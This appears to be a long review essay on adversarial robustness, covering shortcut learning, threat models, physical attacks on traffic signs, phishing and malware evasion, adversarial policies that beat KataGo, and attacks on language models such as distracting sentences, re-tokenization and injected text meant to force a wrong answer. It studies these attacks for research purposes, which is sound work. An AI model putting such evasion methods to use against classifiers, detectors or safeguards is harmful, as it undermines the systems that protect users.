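Models with the same test accuracy can differ because several rules may give the right answers on the same test set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the standard test set but fails when conditions change in a way that should not matter. In the paper's demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere. It had learned the positions, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule.

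A network can score well on a medical task by using a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from three institutions. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could combine this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital to predict pneumonia.

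Suppose a test set has 100 scans from hospital A, 40 of them with pneumonia, and 100 from hospital B, 5 of them with pneumonia. A rule that reports pneumonia in every scan from A and none from B finds 40 of the 45 cases and classifies 135 of the 200 scans correctly, without using any information from the lungs. Testing the rule on more scans from the same two hospitals would confirm its 67.5% accuracy. The rule would be useless at a third hospital with a different token.

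Geirhos and colleagues compare this to rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling subtle colours apart, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. A test score leaves the same doubt about whether a classifier has learned the features people use. Only data on which a shortcut and the intended rule give different answers can settle it.

### Adversarial examples as a kind of distribution shift

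Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued in their 2019 *Distill* comment that adversarial examples are a special case of this wider problem. On their account, models rely on superficial patterns that predict the label in the training data. They described networks that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only high-frequency detail, which looks plain grey to people. Models fail when such patterns change, and an attacker looks for the worst such change. If they are right, adversarial examples are what one should expect from models that already fail under noise, as Ford and colleagues had argued, rather than a strange defect in otherwise superhuman classifiers. Hendrycks and Gilmer wanted researchers to spend less effort on tiny perturbations and more on harder and more varied test sets.

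In their reply (Engstrom et al.), Ilyas and his co-authors mostly agreed, accepting that small perturbations are a tiny part of what models should withstand. But they said that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would not have, not as a sign of patterns that predict the label. They added that finding more such patterns would only strengthen their own argument, which was about whether models use the same features as people.

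Results about natural shifts do not necessarily apply to attacks, even though attacked images do form a shifted distribution. In the mathematical case that Miller and colleagues analyze, a shift of a given size is almost harmless in a random direction but damaging when an attacker chooses the direction for a particular classifier.

Robustness to small perturbations does not reliably help with natural shifts either:

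- Recht and colleagues tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues on their rebuilt test set. It fell almost exactly on the same line as the other classifiers, so its robustness brought no extra accuracy there.
- On ImageNet-A, an adversarially trained network scored 1.68%, compared with 2.17% for an ordinary one. The gap is only about 37 images out of 7,500, but it is not an improvement.
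- Hendrycks and Gilmer reported that adversarial training made networks less sensitive to changes in fine detail but more sensitive to broad, smooth ones. Accuracy in artificial fog fell from 85.7% to 55.3%.
- Hendrycks and Dietterich found a benefit in a test of whether a network's label stays the same as an image gradually shifts, tilts or blurs. A defence called Adversarial Logit Pairing made labels considerably more stable, although attackers had already found a way round it.

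### Which conclusions survive

Of the conclusions drawn from test accuracy, the ranking of classifiers is the most reliable. When the shift is modest and unrelated to the particular classifiers, one that leads by several points on the original test set usually leads on the new data too. Small leads are less reliable. The classifier that ranked first on the original ImageNet test set, with 82.9%, came third on the rebuilt one, and the classifier that ranked fourth, with 82.5%, came first, although both scored 72.2% on the rebuilt set to one decimal place. The hospital tissue images show that under some shifts even a large lead may be a poor guide to which classifier will do better on the new data.

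Predicting the level of performance is much harder. ResNet-50 networks with 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet scored 60.7% when the brightness changed and 9.1% when the contrast did, and neither score can be inferred from the original accuracy. An engineer who knows the kind of shift in advance can estimate the new accuracy from other models already tested on it, but this requires labelled examples of the shifted data. Choosing between two classifiers that score the same on the original test set also requires such examples.

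## Evidence on realistic attackers and deployed systems

Fading light and new hospital scanners cause errors that nobody intended, whereas an adversarial example requires someone who wants the classifier to fail. Many papers on defences justified their work by citing such people, for example someone who alters a road sign, a face or a cheque. Whether these attackers exist, and whether they would bother with small changes to pixels, is a separate question from whether the errors exist. Competence here means dependability only on inputs that somebody has a reason to supply.

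### Spam and malware before 2013

Spammers were evading classifiers long before anyone altered a photograph to mislead a neural network. Carlini and colleagues trace research on such evasion back to 2004. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley identified a common trick, deliberately misspelling words that filters associate with spam, and designed a filter that could cope with it. Gilmer and colleagues single out this study for praise. Other researchers distinguished spammers who need one particular message to arrive from those who are satisfied if any advertisement does.

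According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies that deploy statistical malware detectors often assume that a motivated attacker can fool the detectors. These companies use them where attackers have little reason to try, or to route suspicious files to the right experts.

*Evasion Attacks Against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio et al., 2013) used gradients to disguise malicious PDF files from detectors. Galinkin (2020), in *Research summary*, concludes that defenders in such fields cannot assume their data will keep coming from the same distribution. Any test score depends on that assumption, among others. A filter that catches 99% of last month's spam may do much worse this month because spammers have changed their messages to get past it.

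Defenders have one advantage in spam filtering because attackers often have to move first. A company can collect the new messages and retrain its filter on them. Papers on image defences usually assume instead that the defender finishes a model before the attacker studies it.

### Five kinds of constraint on an attacker

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues said that a paper claiming to improve security must first specify the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the system, whether the attacker or the defender moves first, and how freely the attacker can choose inputs. They divided that freedom into five cases.

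| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with a change that no person can detect | No compelling example found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any change that leaves its content intact | A pirate streams a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A banned visitor gets past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
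| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

A video pirate's viewers want him to succeed. They will put up with odd cropping or footage filmed off a television screen, so a limit on how visible the change may be would rule out the methods pirates really use. A banned visitor has to look like an ordinary person, but the guards don't know what he looked like before, so he has no original image to stay close to.

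More than fifty defence papers used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image from the data and may change it within a norm limit. These rules most closely match the first row of the table. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling case. Attackers who could not make an invisible change would make a visible one or start from a different image, although a subtle change can help them, for instance by making an attack deniable or delaying its discovery.

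A norm would also be a poor limit for an attacker whose changes did need to be invisible. Making every pixel of an MNIST digit lighter by 0.1 has the same L2 norm as turning about eight pixels from black to white, which leaves obvious white marks. Raising or lowering the limit cannot fix this, because at any distance from an image, some versions look almost identical to it and others look plainly different. What people notice also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences.

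The most common example used to motivate research on adversarial examples was an attacker altering a stop sign so that self-driving cars drive through it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that it is far easier to knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so car designers have to deal with missing signs whether or not attackers exist. The other examples were little more convincing. An altered number plate that a camera misreads would only lead to a human review, and a bank teller can compare a misread cheque with its image. Someone impersonating an employee at a guarded entrance would prefer a disguise that fools the guard as well as the camera.

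An even simpler attack is to submit ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and every defence they surveyed was open to it. Their example is a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. People on Twitter fooled it with objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone. Defences that lower accuracy on unaltered inputs make this attack easier. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues mislabelled 12.7% of unaltered photographs, so an attacker would need about eight attempts on average, compared with about 21 for the normally trained network, which mislabelled 4.8%.

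Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed with part of this in a section of the same paper. He accepted that test sets should resemble the conditions of use, but argued that how often errors occur is the wrong measure of security. An error that attackers can find easily, repeat at will and carry over to other models is dangerous however rare it is in ordinary data. He proposed choosing between models according to how often one expects an attacker. If a share p of inputs come from attackers, overall accuracy is

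(1 − p) × accuracy without attack + p × accuracy under attack.

For the CIFAR-10 networks of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 4.5 points and raised accuracy under attacks with an L2 norm of up to 0.5 by 70.9 points. It therefore improves overall accuracy when p, the share of inputs that are attacked, exceeds 4.5/75.4, or about 6%. Goodfellow's example gave a threshold of 7.1% for Adversarial Logit Pairing, but attackers later got round that defence, so its true threshold was higher. Calculating a threshold this way is sensible, but a company has to guess p, which may rise once attackers learn that an attack works.

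### Reasons that do not depend on an attacker

Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues conceded much of this in 2019. They call norm limits a highly limited description of real threats, and add in a footnote that few people have a financial motive to harm self-driving cars. But they give two reasons to study adversarial examples that hold even without attackers. The first is to find out how badly a system could behave in an unpredictable environment, since a system that withstands a determined opponent will probably withstand bad luck. The second is to compare machines with people. Networks match or beat people on some test sets but do worse than random guessing under attack, which suggests to Carlini and colleagues that networks and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways.

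Gilmer and colleagues did not object to studying small perturbations for reasons other than security. They noted that the 2013 paper never mentioned security, and that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant small perturbations as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought this hope had failed, because the best solutions directly optimised the measure used in the toy problem and did not protect against other kinds of change.

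Carlini and colleagues are more hopeful about the toy problem of resisting small perturbations. They accept that a classifier that resists them may still fail against realistic attackers, but argue that one that doesn't will almost certainly fail. This follows if the attacker can make every small perturbation as well as larger changes, as someone uploading an image file can. Someone putting a sticker on a road sign is an exception, because they can make large changes but can't set individual pixels in the car's camera.

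Carlini and colleagues insist that a claim of robustness come with a threat model, because without one it is unclear which attacks would disprove the claim. If a researcher says only that a network is "robust", a critic can defeat it by replacing the whole image, and the researcher can reply that the claim was never meant to cover such attacks. Suppose the researcher instead claims that accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays above 45% when an attacker who knows the weights changes each pixel value by up to 8/255. An attack within those limits that reduces accuracy to 45% or less refutes the claim. An attack outside them does not, though it may show that the defence is of little use in practice.

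The threat model must also specify which errors matter. A malware author wants the detector to pass a malicious file, not to flag a harmless one. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle cryptographers have used since the nineteenth century. The defender may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

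### Altered signs, glasses and turtles

An attacker who alters a physical object cannot choose the lighting, distance or camera. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 94 physical attacks on systems that recognise signs, faces, vehicles and pedestrians. The researchers report that most research still dealt with digital images because physical attacks are harder to carry out. Some of the best-known physical attacks used conspicuous stickers on stop signs and patterned glasses that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else.

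In 2017 Jiajun Lu and colleagues argued that a moving viewpoint would largely protect cars from adversarial signs. They photographed altered stop signs from different distances and angles, and a network still recognised the signs in most of the pictures. Anish Athalye and colleagues responded with alterations designed to work on average over many simulated viewpoints, and they 3D-printed a turtle that a network classified as a rifle from most angles. The turtle shows that changes of viewpoint are not a general defence. But its makers had full access to the network they fooled, which a roadside attacker would not have.

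The best evidence about cars on sale comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which tested published attacks on four commercial models. Of 30 test combinations, two worked every time and 28 always failed, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Each combination had only three runs, at 5 miles per hour. Three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63%, so the study is weak evidence about any single combination. But chance cannot explain 84 failures across 28 combinations.

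Part of the difference lies outside the neural network. Commercial systems tend to keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign must keep it hidden for the car's whole approach. Suppose an attack hides the sign in 95% of video frames, the car records 50 frames, and the frames are independent (real ones are not). The sign then stays hidden for the whole approach only 8% of the time. Memory could instead help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If one false detection is enough, a fake sign that works in 5% of frames would succeed in 92% of approaches under the same assumptions.

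These results show that a whole system can be much safer than the network inside it, at least against attacks designed for other networks. The cars' own networks may still be vulnerable, since nearly all the defences that later failed had also withstood attacks that weren't designed for them. Two of the combinations in this study also worked every time.

### What security companies see

Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, counted more than 2,300 papers on attacks and defences in six years. Over the same period few organisations did anything to protect their models, and in one survey almost 90% said they were not equipped to do so. The consulting firm Gartner predicted in 2020 that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, stolen models or poisoned training data.

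*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) tried to explain why practitioners were so unconcerned about adversarial examples. The group included researchers from Meta and Norton, and much of their answer is about money. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who had pointed out on Twitter that the expensive part of a cybercrime is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious signature, not computing an adversarial example. Berlin also asked why his company should prioritize adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already got through.

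Research papers rarely consider how much money or effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks and 63% focused on computer vision. Only three gave any cost in money, and none measured the human effort involved. Apruzzese and colleagues also criticised Gilmer and colleagues for concentrating on vision and relying on papers from before 2018.

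Their case studies come from systems that people attack every day. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the early ones block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by querying it repeatedly. Few posts reach the deep network at the bottom. Because the final decision combines several layers and may come late, a spammer may not find out what went wrong. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise complain that research in general often studies a model in isolation, when companies use it as one part of a larger pipeline.

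In a public contest in 2021, contestants tried to get phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, past machine learning detectors. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, the contest used ten pages and seven models, and contestants could edit a page's code only if the page still looked the same in a browser. The winning team used 320 queries, fewer than five for each pairing of page and model. The third-place team used 608 but was the first to submit. Apruzzese and colleagues report in slides for a 2023 conference that both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The slides also suggest that the number of queries is a poor measure of effort, since the team that needed the fewest was the last to finish.

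The most direct evidence about real attackers comes from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022, it gave inconclusive results for some 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training set. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers have used for decades. They also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients.

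The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. The 9,000 pages were the ones the detector was unsure about, so they excluded any page disguised well enough for the detector to pass it with confidence. It is also hard to tell from a finished page whether its maker computed a gradient or guessed. Apruzzese and colleagues seem aware of this. On a slide near the end of their talk, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

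### Attackers who search without gradients

Research on network intrusion detection, which looks for hostile traffic, has reached similar conclusions. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticizes earlier assessments for ignoring how deployed models change over time, which makes the models harder to study from outside. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders can neither see the model's gradients nor query it freely, and that attackers cannot change the features of network traffic at will because they depend on one another. It repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection, and it considers crude changes made without knowledge of the model to be the most practical attack.

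But an attacker can exploit the same errors without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients by arguing that they could try random changes to a file and keep whichever worked best. Gradients mainly save computation by showing the attacker where to look. The skilled people on the contest teams also found errors by making changes by hand, and those errors were in all likelihood as real as the ones a gradient would have found. The fact that criminals don't use gradients is therefore weak evidence about how many exploitable errors a detector has.

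Attackers in these fields also have little reason to stay within norm limits. In *Attacks That Matter*, Carlini (2021) says these limits don't matter for malware, where an attacker usually cannot query the detector or learn which features it uses. He urges researchers to work on real systems. A phishing page also has to convince its victim, but Apruzzese, Conti and Wang note that most studies had tested such pages only against detectors. They ran two studies with 470 people to examine how users perceive the pages.

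### Why so few attacks are on record

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called *ATLAS* (2020). The July 2026 version grades techniques as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", which roughly correspond to laboratory results, exercises on working systems and use by real attackers. The next two cases come from its records. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* describes how a red team, meaning people hired or assigned to attack their own side, misled a working system with inputs optimised using the model itself. This exercise shows what an attacker with inside access could do. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* describes adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. This is probably the case that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, so it should not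 count as a separate incident.

A short list of incidents could mean that classifiers are robust, or that they are fragile but criminals have easier methods. Experiments have already shown that ordinary classifiers are fragile, so the list is mostly evidence about attackers. It supports the view of Gilmer and colleagues that few people currently gain from small perturbations, and it gives a company some reason to fix other weaknesses first. It cannot show that attackers would stay away if the easier methods stopped working or the rewards grew.

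The list also leaves out an unknown number of attacks. An attack reaches a public database only if somebody notices the error, keeps the input, recognises that a person designed it, and publishes the case. If each of these four steps happened one time in five, 1,000 successful attacks would produce one or two public reports. Companies have reasons not to publish, and an attack that gets past a malware detector can go unnoticed. A crash caused by an altered stop sign would attract investigators, so the lack of known crashes is better evidence that such attacks are rare than the lack of known evasions is for malware detectors.

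The phishing logs contain no sign of gradient-based attacks, but on balance they are worrying for systems that face attackers every day. Without knowing anything about the model, phishers can leave a detector unsure by making pages that differ from its training data.

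## Go programs and language models

The image classifiers and detectors in these experiments were seldom much better than people at their tasks, so they might have failed because the technology was immature. If so, the gap between average and worst-case performance should close as systems get stronger. The board game Go is a good test because programs have played it better than any person for years. Language models provide another, since researchers can compare models of very different sizes. In both cases, competence means reliably handling the positions or questions that a person would handle correctly.

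### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, each trying to control more of it. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses a search to examine possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

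Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program to beat KataGo. They estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Their attacker started from random settings and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first early versions and then stronger ones with more search. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its weights or gradients. During a game the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

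The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was always above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only three. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against premature passing, this attacker lost every game.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the patched program. It beat the original KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, and in 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a level of search that takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker used about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

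Neither attacker plays Go well. A novice on the research team beat both, and the second ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade, over 2,300 games on a public server. Beginners can beat a program that beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so no single rating of playing strength can put these players in order. When images changed naturally, the ranking of classifiers was the most reliable conclusion from test scores, but in Go even the ranking fails once an opponent trains against a particular program.

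### A misjudged ring of stones

The second attacker begins by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo had until move 189 to save its ring with a move that someone who had played for a few months might have found.

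They also compared pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The change barely affected the score and did not affect the best next move, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. In this respect the pairs closely resemble an ordinary image and its adversarial version. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that such programs struggle to judge groups that loop back on themselves, which are rare in normal games.

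More search corrects some of KataGo's mistakes, but not all of them. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. In five other positions, from games KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

People could learn the strategy too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that someone else was running on the public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since used the strategy against several other leading programs.

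KataGo's strength in ordinary play makes this more striking. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, but with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He had chosen that handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him. So the best player in the world needed two extra stones for a narrow win, while an expert who knew about the rings could give nine away. (The two faced different versions of the program, years apart.)

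Every move in the attack on KataGo was legal and visible, and a person could understand the strategy well enough to carry it out. The attack therefore avoids a common objection to the image experiments, that they reveal only a sensitivity to meaningless pixel noise. The rules of Go also settle whether KataGo was right, since they determine whether the ring is captured. KataGo misjudged whether a group of stones was in danger, which is among the first things a beginner learns. These positions hardly ever arise unless an opponent aims for them, though, so KataGo's record against ordinary opponents still stands.

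### Three attempted repairs

A comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* set out two possibilities. KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that further training could remove. Or it might have so many errors that someone could always train a new attacker, however many the developers fixed.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developers had begun the first in December 2022, when they set a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, to start from positions with rings of stones. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo that had practised on such positions for much longer.

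For the second repair, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained this program from scratch and estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

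| Program under attack | Attacker's strategy | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised on rings, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practised on rings, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practised on rings, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| Practised on rings, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, final attacker | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
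| Nine rounds of training, new attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round program beat every earlier attacker most of the time, just as image defences had withstood the attacks tested in the papers that introduced them. The new attacker needed only 5% as much computation as the program it defeated, although it won just 4% of games when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of ordinary strength in return for more practice against attackers, and at equal search the nine-round program lost 66% of its games to the KataGo network it had started from. Go does not require this trade-off, because a perfect player would be both strong and impossible to exploit.

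The transformer also lost, so convolutional networks cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains only against itself and so faces an opponent with the same blind spots.

Their results fall between the forum comment's two possibilities. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, which looks more like one concept the programs never properly learn than an endless supply of unrelated bugs. But in the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training against them. They think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

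"Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?" proposes a precise standard for the strongest sense of competence. A system is "human-robust" if there is no moment at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. None of the repaired Go programs meets this standard, because an amateur could almost always defend against the attacks that still beat them.

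*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the network cut the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. It also played ordinary Go better than a purely convolutional network. However, the attack was fixed, and the earlier repairs had also withstood fixed attacks.

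### Distracting sentences and reworded problems

Research on language followed the image work by a few years. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) criticised the habit of measuring only average error on held-out data. It used questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, on which the best system scored 84.7% and people 91.2%. (The score, F1, gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.)

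The attack added a sentence to the paragraph that resembled the question without answering it. For a question about when one woman founded a school, the added sentence might give the date when a different woman founded a hospital. Across sixteen systems, the average score fell from 75% to 36%. A person would have little trouble with such a sentence, so the systems were probably relying more on matching words than on understanding the paragraph. Image classifiers relied on similar shortcuts.

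Those systems are long obsolete. *FLUKE* (2025) tested newer models on reworded grade-school arithmetic problems. It compared the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 by "unrobustness", a percentage where higher is worse.

| Change to the problem | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Capital letters | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Active or passive voice | 11 | 2 | 6 |
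| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of all eleven changes | 10.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |

*FLUKE* concludes that model size helps with superficial changes, but with diminishing returns. But in its figures, the largest model did worse than the mid-sized one on seven of the eleven changes, although the differences are only a few points and may be due to chance. Models of every size had difficulty with negation.

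### Whether larger models are more robust

A language model receives text as tokens, short strings from a fixed list, so its input can change while the text stays the same. Software normally splits a text in one standard way, but other splits spell out the same words. For example, "robust" could be one token or two, "rob" and "ust". *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems in several languages, with the text split at random. This reduced performance by 21.09% for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 16.21% for one with 14 billion.

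All the models scored 44 to 45 on these problems with the standard split, so their ordinary scores did not reflect the difference in robustness. Most of the improvement in robustness came between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The comparison was unreliable on multiple-choice tests because the smallest model often failed to follow the instructions, its robustness scores were erratic, and a model that starts with low accuracy can't drop much further.

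Scale therefore seems to improve robustness somewhat, but unevenly and without removing the problem. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), a broad study, likewise describes frontier models as still not robust to adversarial attack and unreliable in unfamiliar settings. All of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the effects may be much larger or smaller in the newest reasoning models. Tests with fixed sets of prompts have also overstated how well safeguards stop language models from answering harmful requests.

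### When a changed question has the same answer

The failures in Go and language are harder to dismiss as artificial than failures on images with noise added to every pixel. A legal Go position or a plain English sentence is an ordinary input, which a system may receive even if no one has computed an attack.

But language has no standard of correctness as clear as the rules of Go. No measure of distance guarantees that two sentences mean the same thing, and changing one word can change the answer to a problem. Suppose a shop has 12 eggs, three of them brown, and the question is how many eggs it can sell. The answer is 12. If three are cracked instead, the answer is arguably 9. A researcher who added the cracked eggs as an irrelevant detail would count 9 as an error, even though the model had read the problem sensibly. Some of the trouble with negation may have a similar cause, since it is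 easy to change a problem's meaning by accident when rewording it with a negation.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) avoids this difficulty by telling the model to ignore everything between two markers and then solve a problem such as 74 + 98. The attacker may write anything between the markers, and one of the attacker's goals is to make the model answer 42. The correct answer is 172 whatever the attacker writes, so nobody has to judge whether the extra text changed the question. But the test no longer measures whether a model can work out for itself which details are irrelevant.

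## Arguments over whether worst-case inputs are a fair standard

Few researchers now deny that a determined search will find errors in image classifiers, Go programs and language models, but they disagree about whether those errors should count against a system that does well on ordinary inputs. Some of their arguments are about whether the system is dependable, and others are about whether it has learned the features people use. An argument that succeeds for one of these kinds of competence can fail for the other.

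### Rare errors and the search for them

A test score weights each error by how often it occurs in the data source. If a person or process selects inputs because they cause errors, that weighting is wrong and a low error rate offers little protection. Gilmer and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

Worst-case inputs can be selected without an attacker. Suppose a company uses a model to score 50,000 candidate designs for a machine part and builds the one with the highest score. The model is right about all but one design in 10,000, but it gives those rare designs the top score even though they are useless. A design picked at random has a 0.01% chance of being useless in this way. The winning design has a 99.3% chance, because that is the chance that the 50,000 candidates include at least one such design.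 Searching more candidates raises the chance further, while the model's average accuracy stays at 99.99%.

Goodfellow, in his dissenting section of the same paper, gives an extreme case. The images that the gradient-sign step can produce have zero volume in the space of all images, so a randomly drawn image would practically never be one of them. But for most undefended networks, an attacker who uses the step is very likely to find an error.

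Worst-case inputs are a fair standard when something is searching for a system's errors. Phishers do this, but hardly anyone has a motive to attack the software that sorts their own holiday photographs. Goodfellow himself thought it was usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

### Failures too costly to happen once

Some failures are so harmful that one in a million is too many, even when no attacker is trying to cause them. In principle this is still a requirement on the average, since "one in a million" is an error rate, but a rate that low is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million inputs from the actual conditions of use, with no errors. A designer who cannot collect that many has to search for failures deliberately or prove that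 there are none.

Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, applied this thought to powerful AI systems in a 2018 essay, *Techniques for Optimizing Worst-Case Performance*. He considered good average performance on the training distribution insufficient because one bad failure by such a system might do irreversible damage. But he asked for something narrower than robust accuracy. He distinguished benign failures, where a system performs badly in an unfamiliar situation, from malign ones, where it keeps acting competently but towards a goal nobody intended. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate every benign failure, but hoped designers could rule out malign ones even in the worst case.

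A panda labelled as a gibbon is a benign failure in this sense. The image experiments support Christiano's premise that good average performance doesn't show how a system will behave on other inputs, but they don't show that a system would pursue the wrong goal. Preventing a few terrible actions may also be easier than getting every label right, because designers can add protection outside the model. Gilmer and colleagues mention phones that check a depth map as well as a picture of the owner's face, and voice assistants that could notify their owners of every command. But nobody can list the situations a general-purpose system might meet, whereas a perturbation budget at least defines a set of inputs to search.

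### Classifiers that ignore too much

The Potemkin-village reading depends on two premises: the attacker's change does not alter the right answer, and anything that had learned what determines the answer would ignore such a change. Work on "excessive invariance" challenges the first premise.

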